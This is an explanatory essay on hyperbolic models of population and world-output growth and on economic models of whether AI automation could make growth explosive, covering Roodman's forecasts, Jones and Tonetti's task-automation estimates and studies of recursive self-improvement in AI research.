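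Birchenall applies the same objection to people who now fear that humanity will die out. If Japan's natural population decline of 0.77% a year were a universal trend, he writes, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. (A constant 0.77% decline would leave about 2 million people alive on that date, so he must have used another rule.) He extends the warning to technology and AI, where rapid progress may be real and important without making growth accelerate forever.

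Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, gave the Austrian news agency APA a more specific explanation, which Tiroler Tageszeitung also reports. He said the formula fits exceptionally well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century, and that falling mortality, especially among children, caused most of the rapid growth. Child deaths cannot fall below zero, so this source of acceleration had to run out eventually. Fitting a curve to total population could not have revealed this limit, because the totals do not show whether growth came from more births or fewer deaths.

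Ediev still thinks the equation may have captured a real feedback between population and knowledge, which works by improving survival. His account is compatible with Kremer's model, since better technology is one reason fewer children die. Even if the feedback is real, it can stop when one of its links fails.

### Later dates for population and output

Roodman lists other fits published since 1960, including papers by Sergey Kapitza in 1996 and Andrey Korotayev in 2007 that fitted the hyperbolic curve directly against time. He finds that papers of this kind do not describe their methods precisely and apparently do not give standard errors. Without an error range, it is hard to say how far a curve must miss before it has failed. An encyclopedia article, *Law of hyperbolic growth of the human population*, notes that critics find Kapitza's work too much like physics, an objection close to Birchenall's.

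In a 2001 paper using De Long's output series, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette put the singularity at 2052, plus or minus ten years. They expected the date to mark a change to a different kind of growth, without anything becoming infinite. In their view, a singularity shows that a model has been extended beyond the conditions it was built for, and that some neglected factor is about to matter.

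Almost any large change would fulfill the forecast, which makes it more believable but harder to test. The change could be a collapse. In one simulation, Roodman takes a model economy that was heading for infinity and makes production use up a natural resource that renews itself slowly. Output at first accelerates much as it did without the resource limit, but as it takes off, the resource runs down and output falls to zero.

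Roodman also fitted his own model to data ending in 2000, so its projections can be compared with what happened next. The table includes those fits and the dated forecasts above.

| Forecast | Data | Method | Date | Standing in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population to 1958 | Least squares | 2026 ± 5.5 | Passed |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population and output | Curve fitted against time | 2052 ± 10 | Open |
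| Roodman, De Long's incomes | Output to 2000 | Maximum likelihood | 2022 (median) | Passed |
| Roodman, his own incomes | Output to 2000 | Maximum likelihood | 2031 (median) | Open, but needs growth of about 34% in 2026 |
| Roodman, preferred | Output to 2019 | Maximum likelihood | 2047 (median) | Open, but needs growth of about 9% in 2026 |

Two forecasts of other kinds are also unresolved. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko extrapolates the population curve since 1700 to 2030 but does not expect growth to follow it. Hanson's dates for a new growth mode run as late as 2162.

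### The 2047 forecast after seven years

Roodman's preferred date is the most important of the dates that have not yet passed, and growth since 2019 provides a first test of it. The growth rates in the table and below are calculated from the hyperbolic equation, using each fit's own B and ignoring random shocks.

With B at 0.55 and output reaching infinity in 2047, the curve implies growth of 6.5% in 2019, 8.3% in 2025 and 8.7% in 2026. Actual growth was 2.9% in 2019 and 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1% for 2026. Output on the curve rises 69% from 2019 to 2026, while growth of 3% a year would raise it 23%, leaving it about 27% below the curve.

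The shortfall is large, but Roodman's full model allows for shocks with a standard deviation of about 10% of output a year. Independent shocks of that size would build up to about 26% over seven years, so the shortfall is a little more than one standard deviation. On this rough calculation, the model would produce a result at least this bad about one time in nine.

Growth since 2019 counts against the forecast but doesn't refute it, mainly because the model assumes much larger shocks than the world economy has had since 1950. If shocks were as small as the record since 1950 suggests, seven years would have been enough to reject a curve that requires growth of 6% to 9%.

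The two fits to data ending in 2000 did worse. The median date from the one that uses De Long's incomes has already passed. For the other to be on track, the world economy would have to grow by about a third this year. These are medians, so the model gives a 50% chance that the singularity comes later, but nobody fitting it in 2000 would have expected growth in 2026 to be as low as 3%.

### Dates that move

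Adding 19 years of data, from 2000 to 2019, made Roodman's median date 16 years later, moving it from 2031 to 2047. His median for population alone is 2175, almost 150 years after von Foerster's doomsday, partly because his estimate of B is about half of von Foerster's.

Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed that the date had been settling down. With the population figures available in his time, they wrote, Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years. Elizabeth I could have done so to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. This is easy to check with newer estimates. If B is 1, population multiplied by the years left is always the same number, so any two population totals determine the date:

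date = (N₂·t₂ − N₁·t₁) / (N₂ − N₁)

Here N₁ and N₂ are the populations in years t₁ and t₂. The table uses Kremer's figures up to 1960 and the rounded UN estimates after that.

| Population totals used | Singularity date |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1000 | 2788 |
| 1000 and 1500 | 2328 |
| 1500 and 1700 | 2159 |
| 1700 and 1800 | 2010 |
| 1800 and 1960 | 2028 |
| 1960 and 1990 | 2030 |
| 1990 and 2000 | 2066 |
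| 2000 and 2020 | 2092 |

The claim about Napoleon holds up, but a forecast based on the totals for the years 1 and 1000 would have missed von Foerster's date by more than 700 years. HYDE's figures fit even less well, giving 3547, 2397 and 2830 for the first three rows. The predicted date became earlier for most of history because population growth was speeding up by more than the equation predicts. It then stayed near 2026 for almost two centuries, which is the best evidence for the equation, but has been getting later since 1990.

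The projected date has also moved later for world output. With B at 0.55, average growth in the 1960s implies a singularity around 2001. Growth in the 1980s implies 2044, growth in the 2010s implies 2065, and the IMF's growth forecast for 2026 implies about 2085.

The predicted date keeps receding because growth is steady. If growth stays at 3%, recalculating the date every year always puts it about 60 years away, so there is no single year in which the forecast clearly fails.

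A better test is to fix the curve now and compare it with future growth rates. With B still at 0.55, a curve that passes through 3.1% growth in 2026 reaches 4% around 2039 and 5% around 2048. Ordinary booms last a few years at most, so a decade of growth averaging 4% or 5% would be hard to mistake for one.

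## Whether AI labour can take the place of population

If AI could do people's work, extra output could buy computers and robots, which would make goods and do research as extra people did in a Malthusian economy. According to the column in World Commerce Review, saving currently adds to the stock of machines but not to the workforce, so investment alone supports only steady growth. Once AI systems can replace workers, saving also adds to the workforce and to the number of researchers.

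### The condition for machines

Let K be the stock of everything that output can buy, including the computers that AI workers run on. The fixed-input share, ρ, is again the weight of the inputs that do not increase with output. Output is then

Y = A · K^(1−ρ)

Suppose that the economy reinvests a constant fraction of its output, s, in K, and that a constant fraction of K does research. Ignoring wear and tear, the two growth rates are

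growth of K = s·Y/K = s·A / K^ρ

growth of A = c·K^λ / A^(1−φ)

The first rate rises if A grows more than ρ times as fast as K. The second rises if A grows less than r times as fast as K, where r is λ/(1−φ), the returns to research. Both can rise at once only if there is room between the two limits:

ρ × growth of K < growth of A < r × growth of K

Growth is therefore hyperbolic when r > ρ, the condition for Kremer's economy with machines in place of people. If r is below ρ, both growth rates eventually fall.

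Roodman derives the same boundary differently. He gives natural resources a share of 0.1, lets every other input respond to output, and finds that the economy cannot stabilise unless φ is below −9. When λ is 1, a φ of −9 means an r of 0.1, which equals the share of the fixed input. Steady growth in his model requires at least one important input that grows independently of output, and human labour has been such an input since births stopped responding to output.

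### Land, labour and partial automation

We take r as 0.32, the aggregate US estimate, and assume shares of 0.1 for land and other natural resources, 0.5 for people and their skills, and 0.4 for machines.

If AI can do everything that people do, only natural resources stay fixed and ρ is 0.1. Since K rises in proportion to A^(1/ρ), a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 10% more machines. The resulting 10% increase in research improves technology by another 3.2%, so growth accelerates. If production still needs human labour, ρ is 0.6. The same 1% improvement then supports only 1.7% more machines, which improve technology by about another 0.5%, so growth slows.

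Between these cases, machines take over some fraction m of the work, and ρ is 0.6 − 0.5m.

| Share of human work that machines take over | ρ | Extra machines from 1% better technology | Further gain in technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.48 | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 0.35 | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| 56% | 0.32 | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| 75% | 0.23 | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| All | 0.10 | 10% | 3.2% |

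The table's 56% threshold assumes that machines already do all the research. If research is only as automated as everything else, 1% more machines adds m% to research input, and the condition becomes r·m > ρ. Machines then have to take over about 73% of the work before growth accelerates.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu derive the basic condition in a different form. They write output as A·K^β and find hyperbolic growth when r + β is above 1, so an r of 0.32 requires a β above 0.68. They think this is easy to meet, because constant returns to scale would make β equal to 1. If land is fixed and has a share of 0.1, β is 0.9, still well above the threshold.

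The most important assumption is that machines can easily substitute for the inputs that remain fixed. In the formula, 10% more machines always raises output by the same percentage, however scarce people become. If the jobs left to people limit total output, those jobs will take a growing share of spending as machine work becomes cheaper, and ρ will rise. An economy could then meet the condition for some years and later fail it.

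### The cost of an AI worker

The condition r > ρ determines whether growth accelerates, but the acceleration can be very slow. With ρ at 0.1, λ at 1 and φ at −2.1, technology eventually grows about 0.27 times as fast as the stock of machines, and the scale effect for output, B, is only 0.14. An economy that starts at 3% growth would reach its singularity in about 230 years. Kremer's formula gives a B of 0.69 for the same values, because he assumes that population adjusts instantly, whereas new machines have to be built out of each year's output.

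With returns to research this low, the feedback through ideas would not produce explosive growth within a few decades if growth starts at 3%. The growth rate would have to jump first, which could happen if AI workers are cheap.

Erdil and Besiroglu show this with a model that has no technological progress at all. Output depends on workers, with a share of 0.7, and on capital, with a share of 0.3. People save a fraction s of output and spend it on ordinary capital and on AI workers that each do the job of an average US worker. Using the size of the US capital stock and labour force, they calculate that growth exceeds 30% a year if

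cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

One estimate puts the cost of hardware to match a human brain at $15,000. One dollar of machine-learning hardware performs about 2 × 10^18 operations a year, and a common guess for the brain is 10^15 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% would be enough for explosive growth, and many Western countries have saved that much.

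This growth is fast but exponential, so it does not depend on r. It depends heavily on the cost estimate. At $30,000 per worker, the required saving rate is 32%, and at $150,000 the economy would have to save everything it produced. Nobody knows whether AI software will use computation as efficiently as the brain does, and a tenfold error in either direction is plausible. The calculation also leaves out land. If land had a share of 0.1 and technology stood still, growth would fall gradually from 30% to about 24% by the time the stock of machines had grown tenfold.

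Hanson reached a similar result in 2001 with a different model, which *Explosive growth from AI automation* summarises. At first, machines are expensive and do only the jobs they are best at, and output grows by 4.3% a year. Once they are cheap enough to do most jobs, growth rises to around 40% a year, close to the rate at which computing capacity was improving.

Output could also grow explosively for a few years without lasting feedback. If automation raised output tenfold over eight years and then had no further effect, growth would average 33% a year in that period.

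### Automating AI research first

The feedback might begin inside the AI industry, where better algorithms let the same chips do the work of more AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version, in which AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and research input rises only in proportion to the quality of the algorithms. For the feedback to sustain itself, a 1% improvement then has to lead to at least another 1%, so r for AI software must be above 1. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, it probably is, because AI software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown. An r above 1 is far higher than the 0.32 for the whole US economy, and the evidence for it comes from a young field over a short period.

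Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, test whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure software by the training compute (the total amount of calculation) needed to reach a given level of ability. If this falls by half, efficiency has doubled. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of efficiency on AI ability > 1

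They estimate the first by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. They estimate the last using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems into one scale. A 1% rise in training compute goes with a rise of 0.065 points on the index, and they assume that a 1% rise in efficiency has the same effect.

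The middle quantity is the hardest to measure, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to just sustain itself. Each point on the index would have to raise research productivity by 15%. A gain of 0.065 points would then add about 1% to research effort and eventually another 1% to efficiency.

Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6%. To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to make researchers more than ten times as productive.

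Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, which strengthens their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. But the return to research is just as uncertain. In one estimate they list, software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, the return would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to 7% per point, and the engineers' figure would exceed it. If the engineers were only twice as productive, the effect would be about 4% per point and the loop would fall short under either estimate of the return. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect to grow as AI gets better at research, so the 9% measured over the past two years is a poor forecast for the next two.

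Fast progress does not by itself show that such a loop is running. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and a system can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates. In the paper's model, the growing difficulty of research can later end the acceleration. The paper also finds that companies that share improvements can be self-amplifying as a group even when none would be alone, so measurements from one company may miss the effect.

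*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in several research sectors make one another more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single sector meets that condition alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

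The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, while Cunningham and colleagues measure AI that still helps human researchers. This difference may help explain why the simulation gives six years even though they find that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. Their calculation also leaves out the loop through output, which they expect to be slower.

### What the models take from history

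Modern economic work on this question starts with Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who in 2017 treated AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. *Explosive growth from AI automation* summarises their results as showing that AI that automates research could raise growth or even cause a singularity under some conditions. But tasks that are essential and hard to improve can keep growth low even when machines do nearly everything else. The three economists use this mechanism to explain why past automation did not accelerate growth.

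In Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), AI can automate more tasks as the computation available to it increases, and people decide how much to invest in chips and research. The model is a tool for simulating scenarios, so its results depend on the user's assumptions about how much computation automation will require.

All of these models take some of their numbers from historical data, but each assumes that machine labour can take the place of human labour.

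| Model | From the historical record | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion, Jones and Jones | Steady growth and stable income shares | Which tasks machines can take over |
| Davidson (2021) | Acceleration before births fell | AI lets capital replace labour |
| *Explosive growth from AI automation* | r of 0.32, US capital and labour force | AI workers match people at about the cost of brain-sized hardware |
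| GATE | Trends in computing and research | How much computation each stage of automation needs |
| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | Recent trends in AI progress | Full automation of software research, 5% elsewhere |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Growth of software efficiency, staff and chips | All research inputs combine into one measure of effort |

Erdil and Besiroglu defend using semi-endogenous theory because it can explain both the Malthusian acceleration and its end, although economists already knew about both when they built the models. They add that the highest long-term growth rates have been around 3% a year, close to the highest rates of population growth, as the theory predicts. They also give some weight to theories in which institutions matter more than the number of workers, under which a larger workforce might not have the same effect.

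*Explosive growth from AI automation* puts the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even", roughly twice Davidson's central estimate from 2021. Davidson's lower figure of 10% appears to combine two judgements. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) reports that he put the chance of human-level AI arriving in time for explosive growth by 2100 at more than 30%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* reports that he put the chance of explosive growth, if AI became advanced enough, at about 30%. Multiplying 30% by 30% gives 9%.

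Estimates for progress in AI alone are higher. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a 50% chance that better software could sustain the acceleration by itself, 65% for better chip designs, and 80% for making more chips. These judgements assume that AI research has already been automated. In a 2025 survey by METR, which evaluates AI systems, experts gave a 20% chance and experienced forecasters an 8% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which counts both chips and software efficiency, would triple by 2029.

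### How machines differ from people

Each extra person in a Malthusian economy was a worker, a possible inventor and a consumer. Machines do not buy food or furniture, which raises the question of who would buy the output of an economy run by AI. Part of the demand would come from building more machines. GWP counts investment as well as consumption, and in the equations above the economy grows by reinvesting output in K. Investors still need to expect that someone will eventually want the product. Some people may prefer goods and services that humans provide, but Erdil and Besiroglu think this objection often underestimates how flexible AI labour could become.

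The separation of worker and inventor is a more serious difference. A growing population brought more farmers, smiths and traders, and any of them could improve their own work. AI may instead become very good at a narrow set of tasks where computers can check the answers, such as programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues show that software efficiency could then accelerate while the abilities that matter for the wider economy do not. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The best reply is that narrow progress could spread, because an AI that is good only at improving algorithms might discover a method that lets other systems learn unfamiliar jobs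 from a few examples.

Copies of one model may also contribute less than the same number of new people, because the copies have the same training and may all try the same approach, while people have different experiences. This would mean a low λ in the idea production function. A lower λ delays the acceleration without preventing it, provided that r stays the same. With ρ at 0.1 and r at 0.32, an economy growing at 30% is about 23 years from its singularity date if λ is 1 and 38 years if λ is 0.25. But if copies add less variety than the researchers in past data, the r estimated from those data will also be too high for AI, and the condition could fail. Developers can add variety by training many different models, and human researchers also duplicate one another's work.

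AI research uses compute as well as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If experiments are essential, each AI researcher will spend more time waiting for chips as the number of researchers grows. Evidence on how far researchers can substitute for experiments is inconclusive.

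Better algorithms may need more chips to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which an AI's ability equals its training compute multiplied by either the compute or the quality of its algorithms, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of compute, ability cannot rise above 100, however good the algorithms become. There is some evidence that past algorithmic improvements have worked best at large scale, but this may be only because researchers expected more chips every year and looked for methods that would use them.

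These objections are strongest when the number of chips is fixed. Over time, chips are part of K, and output can buy more of them, just as a larger harvest could feed more people. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

Machines can therefore multiply far faster than people, whose numbers worldwide have never grown much faster than 2% a year. This removes the biological limit that would eventually have stopped von Foerster's curve. The current pace may still not last, because the AI industry has been growing partly by taking a larger share of investment. Spending that starts at 1% of world output and triples every year would take up all of it in a little over four years. Falling chip prices would delay that limit, but once spending reached it, the stock of chips could grow only as fast as output and chip technology allowed. Delays in building are a smaller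 problem, since Erdil and Besiroglu find that spreading investment over several years only slightly lowers the growth rate in their model.

The last difference is that investment is a choice, whereas population growth in a Malthusian economy followed income. People who expect to be much richer in ten years may prefer to spend more now. On the other hand, AI could raise the return on saving, and it could concentrate wealth among people who save a lot. The condition r > ρ assumes that investment rises in proportion to output. If it rises by only e% for every 1% of output, growth accelerates when

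e > 1 / (1 + r − ρ)

With r at 0.32 and ρ at 0.1, growth accelerates only if e is above 0.82. So a society that invested half of each percentage gain would not get accelerating growth, even with complete automation.

During the demographic transition, higher output stopped leading to faster population growth because families chose to have fewer children. Higher output might likewise stop leading to more AI labour if people chose not to reinvest it. One reply is that a few countries or companies that kept reinvesting would outgrow the rest and eventually account for most of total output. For the same reason, Erdil and Besiroglu think that regulation could prevent explosive growth only with lasting global cooperation. Local opposition can still slow construction. In the United States, it led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

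## What past automation implies for future growth

The condition r > ρ assumes that more machines can always make up for a shortage of human labour. If the economy can't do without some jobs that resist automation, growth depends on how quickly machines take over those jobs. To estimate that speed, some economists have used about seventy years of data on automation in the United States instead of thousands of years of data on world output.

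### Why one free task adds so little

Their models use a task-based production function, in which output comes from many tasks, such as writing software, welding car bodies and looking after patients:

Y = [α₁·Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂·Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y₁ is how much of the first task gets done, and α₁ is that task's weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the other. Hanson used the same CES formula to combine his growth modes.

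When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and economists call the tasks weak links. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that software makes up 2% of gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of a country. If the amounts of software and of everything else both start at 1, the formula simplifies to

Y = 1 / (0.02/software + 0.98/everything else)

Doubling the amount of software raises GDP by 1.0%. Ten times as much software raises it by 1.8%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 2.0%, because everything else stays the same.

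Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the general result. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, GDP grows by a factor of

[1/(1−s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies this formula to four shares of GDP and four values of σ.

| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
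| 2% of GDP (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The figure for cognitive work is rough because Jones and Tonetti simply assume that half of what workers receive, which is about two-thirds of GDP, pays for work that someone could do remotely on a computer. For a small share like software, the gain roughly equals the share if σ is 0.5 and is smaller if σ is lower. For large shares, the gain depends heavily on σ, and at σ = 1 it is infinite.

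Jones makes the same argument for general readers in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Journal of Economic Perspectives, summer 2026). In one of the article's calculations, AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19%, according to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the journal's managing editor. The table gives the same figure for a σ of 0.2.

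### Evidence that σ is below one

Jones and Tonetti rely partly on studies of the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers, which measures how easily firms can replace one with the other. The estimates average 0.3 in a review of many such studies and fall between 0.4 and 0.7 in two recent ones. Some of this substitution happens when firms automate tasks, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower.

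Spending on computers also suggests that σ is not above 1. A chip now has about 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, yet computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If σ were above 1, firms should have spent a growing share on computers as computing got cheaper.

Neither argument measures σ directly. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in January 2026 and 0.3 in March. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) also uses 0.5 and notes that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

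Jones notes that US incomes kept growing at a steady 2% through electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of a computer from the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Jones writes that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

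Jones considers a more pessimistic reading of the record possible, in which each of those inventions was needed to keep growth from slowing and AI is just the next one.

### Measuring automation since 1950

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either people or machines can do each task:

amount of a task = ψk × machines + ψℓ × people

ψk and ψℓ are the productivity of machines and people at that task. Firms automate the task when machines become the cheaper way to do it. A better computer therefore raises ψk on the tasks that computers do, and leaves a worker's productivity at other tasks unchanged.

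The data cover US private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries from 1987 to 2017. Output, employment, capital and income shares come from official statistics. Because there is no official series on which tasks machines do, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports. For each sector, it listed at least a hundred essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated how automated each task was at roughly ten-year intervals.

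Jones and Tonetti estimate that the automated share of tasks in private business was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. They call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to find its margin of error. They have not yet cleaned up the instructions, and those for motor vehicles still refer to the fraction of farms that had automated each task.

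The next step is to work out how fast machines and people improved. As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on fewer of them, which makes labour more productive overall even if nobody gets better at any task. In the model, this effect equals the automation rate divided by (1 − σ). For private business the calculation runs:

1. Labour-augmenting productivity, which is output per worker adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year.
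2. Concentrating people on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 points.
3. That leaves about −0.1% a year for people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of productivity combined.
4. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, so better machines must have contributed about 1.3 points. Machines receive 35% of income, so their productivity must have grown about 3.6 points a year faster than people's. (The rounded figures give 3.7.)

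The calculation assumes that the tasks firms automate next use at least as much labour as the average remaining task, which makes 3.6 points a minimum. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. If so, firms will tend to automate the tasks that take people a lot of time.

Jones and Tonetti's finding that people barely improved is less surprising given that the official figures already count extra schooling as additional labour. They give the example of inverting a matrix by hand, which a college graduate today would probably not do much faster than one from 1950.

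| Sector | TFP growth per year | Remaining human tasks automated per year | Machines' lead over people, points per year | TFP growth lost without further automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
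| Software | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

The paper's headline result, that machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people, comes from the lowest figure in the fourth column. In January, Jones and Tonetti put the gap at 5 points. The data did not change between the two drafts, and the March draft gives the same figures as January's when σ is set back to 0.5.

The automation rate matters even more. If ChatGPT's estimates are twice the true rate, the minimum lead in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Machines could still have improved much faster than people, but the calculation would no longer show it.

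### How much past growth came from automation

By one definition, which counts only the gain from switching a task from people to machines, automation adds nothing to growth, because firms make the switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machines keep improving at the task and people would not have.

To count that later gain, Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen from 35% to almost nothing, and further improvements would hardly have mattered. TFP growth in private business would have been at least 87% lower. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for each sector, starting in 1950 for agriculture and 1987 for the four industries. Private business has the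 highest figure mainly because its lost growth accumulates over a longer period than in the four industries.

The 87% figure also depends on σ. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen without new automation. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, puts the figure at "around half". The calculation also assumes that machines would have improved at the same pace if firms could not have automated new tasks, although Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that researchers would probably have worked on different things in that case.

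### Simulating the next fifty years

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with λ = 1 and φ = −2, so the returns to research, r, are one-third. Research uses a fixed fraction of output, so automating production also automates research. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Wages rise relative to the cost of machines, so firms automate more tasks, output rises, and the economy spends more on research.

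The future depends partly on tasks that no one has yet automated, about which the past data say little. Jones and Tonetti therefore simulate three possibilities:

- Machines eventually do everything, and growth becomes explosive.
- People always do 3% of tasks, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve.
- In the baseline, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

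They run all three possibilities with two sets of numbers. In one set, "A.I. as a continuation of historical patterns", machines improve relative to people as fast as they have in private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. The three possibilities produce almost the same path for about 75 years.

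In "A.I. as a break with the past", machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060, within forty years of the simulation's start in 2020. US growth in 2020 was far below 4.2%, so the dates are better read as years after machines begin to improve at the computer industry's pace.

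In May 2026, Jones showed a newer version of the fast scenario, called "Moore's Law Everywhere". In it, growth rises from 4.7% to 7.3% and then to 13% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti regard their two sets of numbers as extremes and expect a mix of both.

Korinek and colleagues describe an even faster scenario in a paper published in September 2026 by the research institute of the AI company Anthropic. They assume a pace of AI instead of inferring it from past automation, and they do not assign probabilities to their scenarios.

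| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | AI adds less than half a point to growth |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Close to the median expectations in a survey of 10,980 US adults |
| Extreme | 32% higher | GDP growth of 15% a year by 2030; AI does almost half of today's cognitive work |

The 15% growth in this model comes mostly from AI taking over a lot of work in a few years. Faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, and the model cannot produce a singularity. It covers only cognitive work and stops at 2030, largely because it leaves out robots. In their January slides, Jones and Tonetti describe a similar temporary boost. With σ at 0.5, free cognitive work would raise GDP by 50%. If that increase took a decade, it could add around 5 percentage points to annual growth during that decade.

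### A feedback close to the threshold

Whether growth in Jones and Tonetti's baseline eventually explodes depends on the combined strength of the feedback, which they call Φ:

Φ = r × (θℓ + θk × capital share / labour share)

θℓ and θk are the percentages by which 1% more ideas raises the productivity of people and machines. This is another form of the requirement that ideas return enough to outweigh an input that does not grow with output, in this case human labour. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth in income per person settles at Φ·n/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth.

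For private business, θℓ is 0.5, θk is 4.13 and capital's long-run share is 36%, so Φ is 0.95. If population grows by 1% a year, long-run growth is 19% a year. The economy takes centuries to approach that rate, so the same model can give 2.5% growth in 2075.

Raising the capital share from 36% to 38% would push Φ above 1, and the actual share in 2023 was 42%. In January, with σ at 0.5, Φ was 1.40 and the baseline did explode, though slowly. Jones and Tonetti estimated the time to the singularity with the hyperbolic equation that others have fitted to world output, setting the scale effect, B, to Φ − 1. An economy growing at 1.4% a year would then reach its singularity in 1/(0.40 × 0.014), or about 178, years.

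They also give a rough way to calculate Φ from the data:

Φ ≈ [0.5% + automation rate/(1 − σ)] / 3%

The 0.5% is the assumed improvement in people, and the 3% is the initial growth of total output. With σ at 0.3, Φ reaches 1 at an automation rate of 1.75%, just above the 1.7% that ChatGPT's estimates imply. Half that rate would give a Φ of about 0.6 and long-run growth of 1.3%, which is below today's. The past data therefore don't settle what happens in the very long run, but they imply slow growth for the next few decades whether Φ is above or below 1.

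### Whether AI breaks the pattern

The critics mostly accept the accounting of past growth and dispute its use as a guide to AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responds to the January draft. He objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and suggests several changes:

- Companies have a strong incentive to aim research at the tasks that hold up everything else, but in the model new ideas improve machines at all tasks alike.
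- Better AI could speed up AI research directly, but the model has only one kind of idea.
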